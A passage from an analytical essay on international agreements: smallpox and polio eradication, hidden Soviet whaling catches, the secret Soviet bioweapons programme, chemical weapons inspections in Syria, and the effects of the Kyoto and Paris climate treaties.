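Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that eradication very nearly failed. His theory explains why governments could eradicate smallpox without a world government to compel them, but it explains less well why they almost let the effort collapse for lack of a few million dollars.

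### American money and Soviet vaccine

Soviet delegates had stayed away from WHO for most of the decade before Zhdanov made his proposal. Manela (2010), in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, links their return to Nikita Khrushchev's policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, much of it to India and other Asian countries. The United States gave about 190 million doses and paid most of the foreign costs of the campaign in western and central Africa.

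The dollar figures understate the Soviet share. The programme's accounts valued donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, but making it in an industrial country cost $30 to $40. At that cost, the Soviet doses would have been worth $42 million to $56 million, although some of them arrived before 1967.

*Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Cold War first prevented the United States and the Soviet Union from working together and later encouraged it. Both wanted practical results from détente, and the United States hoped to repair the damage the Vietnam War had done to its reputation. The work also required much less trust than arms control, because giving vaccine or money made neither country more vulnerable. Their cooperation had limits, however, and the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon during the same period.

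### Why polio has been harder

WHO's members voted to eradicate polio in 1988, when it paralysed about 1,000 children a day. By 2000 cases had fallen by about 99 percent, according to *Population Immunity and Polio Eradication*. Of the three types of wild virus, one stopped circulating in 1999 and another in 2012. In 2004 the people running the campaign expected to finish in about a year. More than two decades later, wild polio is still endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

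The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) counts 48 wild polio cases worldwide by late October. Afghanistan had 42 of them, twice as many as in all of 2025. Afghan officials blame the return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026) puts Pakistan's total at six by early October, after 31 the year before. These totals exclude outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio, which have paralysed more people than wild polio in recent years.

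| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Infections that are easy to recognise | Nearly all, by the rash | About 1 in 200, by paralysis |
| People infected by each case if nobody is immune | 3 to 5 | About 6 |
| Share who must be immune | 70–80% | About 83% |
| Main vaccine | One dose, withstands heat | Several doses, must stay cold |
| Risk that the vaccine starts outbreaks | Negligible | Small but real |

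The biggest difference between smallpox and polio is that polio can spread silently. By the time one child is paralysed, the virus has probably infected a couple of hundred other people, so vaccinating around known cases comes too late. In 2004 scientists discovered that one type of poliovirus had been circulating unnoticed in Sudan for more than three years, although the country's surveillance had appeared satisfactory.

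Polio's oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from person to person and occasionally regains the ability to cause paralysis. This risk also weakens the financial case for eradication. In 2004, Barrett estimated that eradication would save the world $1.5 billion a year, assuming that countries could then stop vaccinating. Two years later, he, Miller and Henderson found it hard to foresee a time when countries could stop. If rich countries must keep vaccinating anyway, paying to eliminate polio abroad looks more like aid than an investment.

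When one region stops vaccinating, disease can spread to many countries. In 2003 and 2004, leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano halted polio vaccination, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused sterility. Polio spread from Kano to at least nine previously polio-free countries, and WHO had to organise emergency vaccination across an area with more than 300 million people.

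### The remaining virus

Smallpox could still return from a laboratory. In 1978 a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the medical school in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. The United States and Russia each keep stocks of the live virus. Cali Slair writes on the history website Not Even Past that both countries have repeatedly put off destroying their stocks on the grounds that researchers need the virus to develop new medicines. Live virus has also turned up in laboratories that had no authority to hold it.

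Destroying the official stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone for good. Miller and colleagues warned that scientists were learning to build viruses from published genetic sequences. In 2018 a Canadian team reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. Routine vaccination ended around 1980, so most people alive today have never had the vaccine.

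## Whaling quotas and the biological weapons ban: agreements broken in secret

During the years when the Soviet Union gave away more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine, its whaling fleets were secretly breaking an international agreement it had signed in 1946. From 1975 the Soviet Union also broke the treaty that bans biological weapons. No member of either agreement seemed to be cheating on a large scale. Governments met, sent reports and argued about details, and few people outside the Soviet Union knew how unreliable some of those reports were.

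### A shared quota and a race to catch

Whales on the high seas are close to Hardin's open pasture. Any country with ships can hunt them, and if one fleet spares a whale, another may kill it. In the twentieth century whalers killed nearly three million large whales, largely for oil used in margarine and soap. In December 1946 fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling. Under its terms a new body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), would decide how many whales members could kill, of which species and in which months.

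The IWC set a single limit for the Antarctic and measured it in "blue whale units", based on how much oil each species yields. One blue whale counted the same as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. A fleet that caught mainly fin whales therefore had an incentive to kill any blue whale it met, however few were left.

The convention also forbade the IWC to divide the limit among countries. Hunting stopped when the combined catch reached the limit, so each fleet tried to take as much as possible before then. Delegates called this race the "Whaling Olympics". If 15 equal fleets shared a limit of 15,000 units, each would take 1,000. If one fleet then doubled its catcher boats, its catch would rise to 1,875, and each of the others would fall to about 940. Once the others doubled their boats too, every fleet would be back at 1,000 with much higher costs.

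Owners who had paid for so many boats wanted a high limit. In 1954 the IWC's scientists recommended 14,500 units, but the commission kept the limit at 15,500. The Dutch delegation argued for years that the evidence of decline was too uncertain to act on. Any member could also exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. In 1962 the main whaling countries agreed outside the convention on national shares of the limit. The stocks were already collapsing, and the limit fell to 4,500 units by 1965–66.

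In *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark pointed out a cause besides competition: whales breed too slowly to be a good investment. A stock worth 1,000 that grows by 4 percent a year gives its owner 40 a year forever, but if he kills all the whales and invests the money at 8 percent, he gets 80 a year. So even a company that owned every whale might have hunted them close to extinction.

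### The hidden Soviet catch

*Too Much Is Never Enough*, by the marine biologists Ivashchenko and Clapham, reconstructs the Soviet fleets' actual catch from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists. From 1948 the fleets killed almost 180,000 more whales than the Soviet government reported, a difference equal to about a third of their total catch.

| Soviet catch | Reported | Actual |
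|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Blue, Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| North Pacific right | 11 | 681 |

The Soviet government overstated the catch of fin whales, which were legal to hunt, perhaps to make the number of whales match the amount of oil and meat. All commercial whaling of right whales had been banned for years. Only about 30 right whales now survive in the eastern North Pacific. In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two Soviet fleets killed 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic, and whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand soon closed because there were no whales left to catch.

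Planners in Moscow set production targets without regard to how many whales there were. Crews that met the target earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salary, and the planners often made one year's catch the next year's target. In 1966 inspectors on one fleet found that 73 percent of its catch broke the rules, yet the fleet still missed its target. The industry broke the rules because it could not have met its targets legally, not because the government had carefully weighed its gains from free-riding.

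Until 1972, no independent observers checked whalers' catch figures. Soviet captains disguised ships and tampered with scientific data, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*. Soviet delegates supported lower catch limits in the 1950s, and by 1960 some Norwegian whalers suspected this was because the limits would restrain only the Soviets' competitors. Norway first proposed international observers in 1954, but the Soviet Union and others delayed the scheme for 17 years. At one point the Soviet delegation insisted that observers on its ships come only from communist countries.

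When the scheme began, Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how catcher boats radioed ahead when they had killed an illegal whale, so that the factory ship's crew could distract the inspector for the half hour it took to cut the animal up. Some Japanese observers knew what was happening, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time.

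Japan falsified its records too. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2016) compared Japan's reports on sperm whales with the true data from a Soviet fleet that hunted in the same hemisphere before the observers came. Japan reported that 98 percent of the females it killed were long enough to be legal, while under 3 percent of the females killed by the Soviet fleet were.

Other members suspected that the Soviet figures were false. In the early 1960s three scientists working for the IWC found that the Soviet data made no sense and left most of them out of their analysis. Norway did not accuse the Soviet Union openly for fear that it would leave the convention, and the IWC had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. The commission also made bad decisions because of the false figures. Soviet reports showed large catches of male sperm whales in the North Pacific,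 so the IWC lowered the minimum length to shift hunting towards the smaller females. In fact, the Soviet fleets had already killed too many females.

The under-reporting of whale catches came to light only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to President Boris Yeltsin, told an American biologist about it, according to NOAA Fisheries. Former Soviet whale biologists, some of whom had taken personal risks to keep the real figures, then helped correct the record.

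### The moratorium and the shrinking market

In 1982 the IWC voted by 25 to 7 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, and the moratorium is still in force. Whaling had already been shrinking for years. The world catch peaked in 1964 at 91,783 whales, according to Inverse, and the annual catch had fallen below 20,000 before the vote. Vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in margarine, the United States had banned imports of whale products, and most whaling companies had run out of whales. Most of the governments that voted for the ban had no whaling industry, so they gave up nothing by supporting it. These facts weaken the moratorium as proof that countries can save a shared resource, which is how people often cite it.

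Humpbacks have made the best-known recovery. Only a few hundred were left off eastern Australia in the early 1960s. The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026) reports that about 50,000 humpbacks were making their annual journey to the Antarctic in September 2026. But the recovery began well before the moratorium. The IWC protected southern humpbacks in 1963, and their numbers began to rise once the Soviet fleets stopped killing them. Antarctic blue whales, which the IWC also protected in the 1960s, are still at a small fraction of their original number.

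The moratorium probably did more for species that were still common in 1982, especially the small minke whale, because a few countries wanted to keep hunting them. Norway objected to the ban, so it is not bound by it. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut Japanese boats out of American fishing grounds. It then kept whaling under an exemption for scientific research, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic hunt did not qualify. In 2019 Japan left the IWC, gave up Antarctic whaling and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Japan's departure has done limited damage because the Japanese now eat about 1 percent as much whale meat as they did in the early 1960s.

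Whalers have killed more than 45,000 whales since 1986 (Jennifer D., *IWC70 Hobart 2026*), or about 1,100 a year, far fewer than before the moratorium. Three countries still hunt commercially (Kämmerer, *Die Internationale Walfangkommission (IWC)*, 2026). At the IWC's meeting in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a path back to commercial whaling, but the proposal was no longer under consideration by the last day (Kessler, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). The moratorium has lasted 40 years, but the convention failed when whaling was a big business and has worked mainly since the industry shrank.

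### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but let countries keep them. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced America's without waiting for an agreement, partly because his advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for them. That cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, but they may work with dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes, such as making vaccines.

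The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union refused to let foreigners inspect sites on its territory, and American officials doubted that inspections could work, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The United States also gave up little by signing because it was already disarming. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

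The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the ban. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business. The programme was the largest known of its kind in any country, and a common estimate of its workforce is 60,000. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

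In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while the American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory. In 1988 Soviet doctors repeated the meat story to audiences in the United States, and some Western scientists found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons. After the Soviet Union fell, Meselson took a team to the city to interview the victims' families. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

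A senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev but did not accuse him in public. In 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Russia let British and American experts visit some civilian sites but never opened its military laboratories, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. The US State Department has said in recent years that it believes Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

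Fear of American cheating may have been one reason for the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same work. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites and saw that the Americans had abandoned them. If his superiors shared that belief, inspections in the United States might have removed this reason for the programme, but not others, such as the thousands of careers that depended on it.

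### The failed protocol of 2001 and the talks in 2026

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits, and would have created an organisation to investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American defence research and company secrets. Without American support, the negotiations collapsed.

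Experience in Iraq supports both sides of that argument. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol would have provided, yet Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from them for four years. The inspectors eventually forced an admission, partly by tracing imports that Iraq could not explain. An inspection system that misses some cheats can still make cheating slower and riskier, as nuclear inspections do.

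A working group has been discussing how to strengthen the convention since 2023. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the convention still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology are making biological weapons easier to obtain. Khotcholava argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that any new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment.

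Guterres said the convention had helped to prevent catastrophe for more than 50 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). It may well have, because it made biological weapons disreputable and forced governments that wanted them to work in secret. But one of the treaty's main sponsors was building them on a vast scale for the first 17 of those years.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Syria

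The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declare their weapons, destroy them under inspection and open parts of their chemical industry to visits. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member state, though none ever has. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

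Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW confirmed that they were destroyed. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that the declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. Inspectors documented many further chemical attacks and found the Syrian armed forces responsible for several. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia blocked punishment by the Security Council.

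After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors look for the chemical weapons he had hidden. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such effort since 2014. OPCW members had restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

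Russia's case also shows the limits of counting declared stocks. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies responsibility.

Still, disarmament reduced the harm in Syria. Assad could not use the 1,300 tonnes he had given up, and most of the later attacks used chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin. Inspectors could also tell other governments within a few years that Syria was cheating, but the Security Council would not agree to impose a penalty.

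### How long a breach can stay hidden

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. In the ten-state example, a cheat gains 7 a year until the others find out and stop cooperating, and then loses 11 a year. A government that values each year at 90 percent of the year before loses by cheating if the others find out after one year, but gains if the secret lasts nine years. The Soviet whaling fraud began 24 years before observers came on board and 45 years before the world learned its size. By contrast, scientists measuring the air exposed the illegal CFC-11 within about six years.

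The speed of detection also affects how much a clean record proves. Suppose, using invented figures, that one treaty in five has a major member that secretly breaks it, and that the chance of the breach coming to light within ten years is 50 percent without inspections and 90 percent with them. After ten years without a scandal, the probability that someone is cheating is still 11 percent for a treaty without inspections, but only about 2 percent for one with them. Someone listing successful treaties in 1985 could easily have included the Biological Weapons Convention, which had about 100 members and no proven violations.

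Measuring the harm directly is a better guide to whether an agreement is being kept than counting its members or reading their reports. Australian whalers could tell in the early 1960s that the humpbacks were disappearing, regardless of the official catch figures. A secret weapons programme may leave nothing comparable to measure until an accident happens or someone uses the weapons.

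## Climate change: three decades of agreements and their results

Governments have had little need to cheat on climate agreements in secret, because they could set themselves easy targets or withdraw. They adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Yearly global greenhouse-gas emissions are about 50% higher than in 1990. But they are growing more slowly than before, and analysts expect almost 1°C less warming by 2100 than they did at the time of the Paris Agreement. It is harder to say how much of that improvement the agreements caused.

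### Why emissions are harder to give up than CFCs

Limiting climate change is an aggregate-effort good, and almost every country's share of the effort is small. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates that five more years of emissions at today's level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. The figure comes from the summary of its 2026 report, part of an annual series comparing governments' plans with their climate goals, as reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). A country that produces 1 percent of global emissions would therefore prevent about 0.001°C of warming if it emitted nothing for five years, at its own expense.

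A power company also has to pay for a wind farm now, while most of the damage it prevents lies decades ahead, when few of today's politicians will still be in office. A government that discounts the future at 4 percent a year would spend only about $55 today to prevent $1,000 of damage in 2100. At 2 percent, it would spend about $230.

A serious climate policy imposes costs on many more people than the Montreal Protocol did. The protocol restricted CFCs, a minor product with a few large makers. Coal, oil and gas supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) attributes more than 70 percent of global emissions to them. They are the main business of some very large companies and the main income of several governments, and steel, cement, transport and farming also depend on them.

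### Kyoto's targets for rich countries

The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks* explains that the 1992 convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but set no targets or timetables for cutting emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required industrial countries to bring their emissions an average of 5 percent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. They could meet part of their targets by buying permits from one another or paying for cuts in poorer countries. China, India and other developing countries had no targets, because rich countries had caused most of the problem and could better afford to act.

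In July 1997, five months before governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that left developing countries without commitments or seriously harmed the American economy. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 percent, so when it refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto did not restrict trade with outsiders, so the United States lost no trade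 by staying out.

Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol with a target of cutting its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level. By 2010 they were more than 15 percent above that level, largely because of growing oil and gas production. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30 percent added as a penalty. Canada avoided this by announcing in December 2011 that it would leave the treaty. Its environment minister said staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Barrett had pointed out years earlier that a country could escape the penalty by refusing to accept a target for the next period, or by negotiating an easy one. Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020 and covered less than 15 percent of the world's emissions.

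### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

All 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period complied, although nine of them had to buy permits or credits. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen calculated in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that the group beat its combined target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. They attributed 2.2 billion of this to "hot air", the gap between the targets of Russia and other former communist countries and their much lower emissions after their economies collapsed. Climate policy didn't cause the collapse, so the compliance record is weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

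To measure the Kyoto Protocol's effect on emissions, researchers have to estimate what its members would have emitted without targets. *Did the Kyoto Protocol Fail?* (2016), by Nicole Grunewald and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso, used data on 170 countries from 1992 to 2009 to compare countries that had targets with similar countries that had none. Those with targets emitted about 7 percent less carbon dioxide.

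Two later studies used versions of the synthetic control method and reached different conclusions. The method compares a country that had a target with a group of countries that had none, weighted so that their combined emissions matched that country's in earlier years. If the country's emissions later fall below the group's weighted total, the treaty may be the reason. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) applied the method to individual countries and found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced the emissions of its major members. Nada Maamoun (2019) analysed the members together and found that their emissions were about 7 percent lower than they would have been without the treaty.

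Pooling the countries makes a small average effect easier to detect, which may explain much of the disagreement. But pooling does not correct for differences between members and non-members. For example, the 2008 financial crisis hit industrial countries harder than most developing ones, and the artificial twins consist largely of developing countries, so some of the 7 percent could be due to the recession.

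Even a real cut in a country's emissions may not help the climate if production moves abroad. Suppose a European steelworks closes because of climate policy, and its customers buy the same steel from China. Europe's emissions fall, but global emissions do not, and they may rise if the Chinese plant burns more coal than the European one did. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr therefore estimated both the emissions inside each country and its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from making its imports but not its exports.

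Economists studied the Kyoto Protocol's effect on emissions in 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Countries that care about the climate might have joined Kyoto and cut their emissions anyway, so the economists needed a factor that predicted whether a country would accept a target but did not directly affect its emissions. They used membership of the International Criminal Court, which reflects a general willingness to join treaties. They found that Kyoto reduced emissions inside the committed countries by about 7 percent but left their carbon footprints unchanged. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), by the same economists, found that Kyoto increased the carbon contained in these countries' imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent.

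If they are right, Kyoto did nothing for the climate. However, their data end before the first target period began, and China joined the World Trade Organization in the middle of the years they studied. Its exports would have risen sharply even without Kyoto, so the two causes are hard to separate completely. Still, the range of plausible effects is narrow. The countries with targets produced about a quarter of the world's emissions, so a 7 percent cut with no shift of emissions abroad would have lowered the global total by less than 2 percent. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 40 percent between 1997 and 2012.

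### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein's comparison of Kyoto and Montreal makes the American refusal less surprising. Using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, Sunstein reported that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. That is less than four cents in benefits for every dollar spent, compared with about $170 under the ozone treaty.

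Part of the reason is that Kyoto would have done so little. It covered only rich countries for a few years and would have lowered temperatures in 2100 by a small fraction of a degree. The United States would have received an eighth of the estimated $96 billion benefit to the whole world but paid nearly all of the estimated cost, because its emissions were growing quickly and it would have had to buy permits from countries such as Russia.

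The benefits would have needed to be 27 times larger to match the American costs, and estimates of climate damage have since risen by roughly that much. The models behind Sunstein's figures implied that a tonne of carbon dioxide does a few dollars' worth of harm. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the harm at about $190. If the United States bore an eighth of that damage, each tonne would cost it roughly $24, so it would gain from any cut that cost less than that per tonne, even if no other country did anything. At the old value, it would gain only from cuts that cost well under a dollar a tonne.

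The newer figures depend heavily on the weight given to future damage. At a discount rate of 2.5 percent instead of 2 percent, the agency's estimate falls to about $120. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024) that a tonne does more than $1,000 of damage worldwide and about $200 in the United States alone. If so, America has enough at stake on climate to act alone, as it had on ozone. Their estimate is far above most others, though, and Sunstein's explanation concerns what American officials believed around 2000, when they had no such figures.

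### Paris and its national pledges

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and to try for 1.5°C. Each country writes its own plan for cutting emissions, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to make it more ambitious every five years. Countries must report on their progress, and every five years they review how far their combined effort falls short. There is no penalty for missing a target or for setting a weak one.

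This design solved Kyoto's participation problem. Almost every country joined, including China, India and the United States, but a government could still free-ride by promising only what it would have done anyway. Supporters of the Paris design hoped that regular comparison would embarrass governments into doing more, and that each round of pledges would make the next one easier. Only about two-thirds of countries have submitted the 2035 plans that were due in 2025.

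The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump withdrew in his first term, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. A month later the United States gave notice that it was also leaving the 1992 convention. That withdrawal will take effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that the United States was the first industrial country to ratify the convention and is the first country to announce that it is leaving.

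Anne Olhoff, lead author of UNEP's report, told the Associated Press that the change in American policy would probably add 0.1°C to warming by 2100, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Climate Action Tracker, a research group that assesses governments' climate policies, estimates the effect of removing the American targets at 0.06 to 0.07°C. UNEP used the group's data, so the two figures are not independent.

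The other members met in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 for their yearly conference, COP31. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the talks lasted longer than any previous ones and failed to produce the main agreement, the "Antalya pact". The EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the text because it contained no clear reference to reducing fossil fuels. Delegates did adopt many smaller decisions, and around 80 countries signed a separate pledge to get 35 percent of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035.

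Accounts differ on who was to blame for the pact's collapse. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a small group of countries blocked any language on fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out, and says that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak promises of money. Its publisher, Third World Network, campaigns on behalf of developing countries. In either case, the rules help explain the deadlock, because the climate convention works by consensus, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts by a two-thirds vote. But the pact would not have obliged any country to cut its emissions, so its failure has little direct effect on the climate.

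### Emissions and expected warming in 2026

Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that total greenhouse-gas emissions were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

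Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels should fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The fall may not last, because it is due partly to the war in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies and cut oil emissions by 1.9 percent, as well as to solar and wind power. China's emissions are set to fall by 0.9 percent and America's by 1.3 percent, while India's are set to rise by 4.4 percent. Emissions from forest loss and peat fires have more than cancelled the fall in fossil emissions, so total carbon dioxide emissions will reach 43.3 billion tonnes. This is the highest figure for any year, according to Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026).

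The table shows projected warming by 2100, compared with pre-industrial times. The first column comes from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*.

| | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Countries meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |

These numbers are less precise than they look. *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (Jendrischik, 2026) explains that UNEP's 2.8°C figure means warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below that level. Warming has a 10 percent chance of exceeding 3.4°C. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C.

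UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will exceed 1.5°C for decades. On the best path it still considers feasible, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require cutting emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 and removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. Staying below 2°C would require a cut of 24 percent by 2035, but countries' pledges add up to 11 to 15 percent.

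### Policy, cheaper technology and revised calculations

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, Climate Action Tracker expected warming of about 3.6°C under the policies of the time. It now expects about 2.7°C. UNEP credits the agreement with a "pivotal" role in reducing projected warming, according to Carbon Brief. But projections can also fall because technology gets cheaper or because analysts change their data or methods.

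Estimates of future warming can change because of new methods and data as well as new policies. UNEP's estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* attributes a third of the drop to a change in UNEP's calculation and the rest to new national plans and measures. Climate Action Tracker raised its estimate from 2.6 to 2.7°C in 2026, mostly because of new historical data and refined projections. It finds that good and bad policy decisions have cancelled each other out for five years in a row, so most of the improvement since 2015 came before 2021.

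Technology has clearly contributed a great deal to the decline in projected warming. The price of solar power fell by around 90 percent in the 2010s, and solar and wind have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts of 2015. The Global Carbon Project finds that wind, solar and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. Some of the decline in projected warming would therefore have happened without any further climate policy.

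However, governments helped make the technology cheap. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018) that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, caused about 60 percent of the fall in the cost of solar panels since 1980. A few countries, above all Germany, Japan and later China, paid for most of the market's growth. No treaty required them to do so, and they did it partly to build up their own industries.

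Estimates of how much climate laws and policies have directly reduced emissions vary widely. *Reduction in Greenhouse Gas Emissions from National Climate Legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) compared 133 countries and concluded that climate laws had lowered global carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, or about a seventh. *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions* (Stechemesser et al., 2024) looked for sudden drops in emissions after the introduction of about 1,500 policies in 41 countries. It found only 63 successful cases, which together saved between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes.

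The first study may credit laws with cuts that would have happened anyway, since countries whose economies are already becoming cleaner find it easier to pass them. The second would miss a policy that works gradually. The true effect of national policies is probably between the two estimates, real but moderate. The effect of the Paris Agreement must be smaller, because many of those laws predate it and governments would have passed some of the later ones without it. Nobody has a credible figure for how much of the 0.9°C the treaty caused.

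### Free-riding or conflict at home

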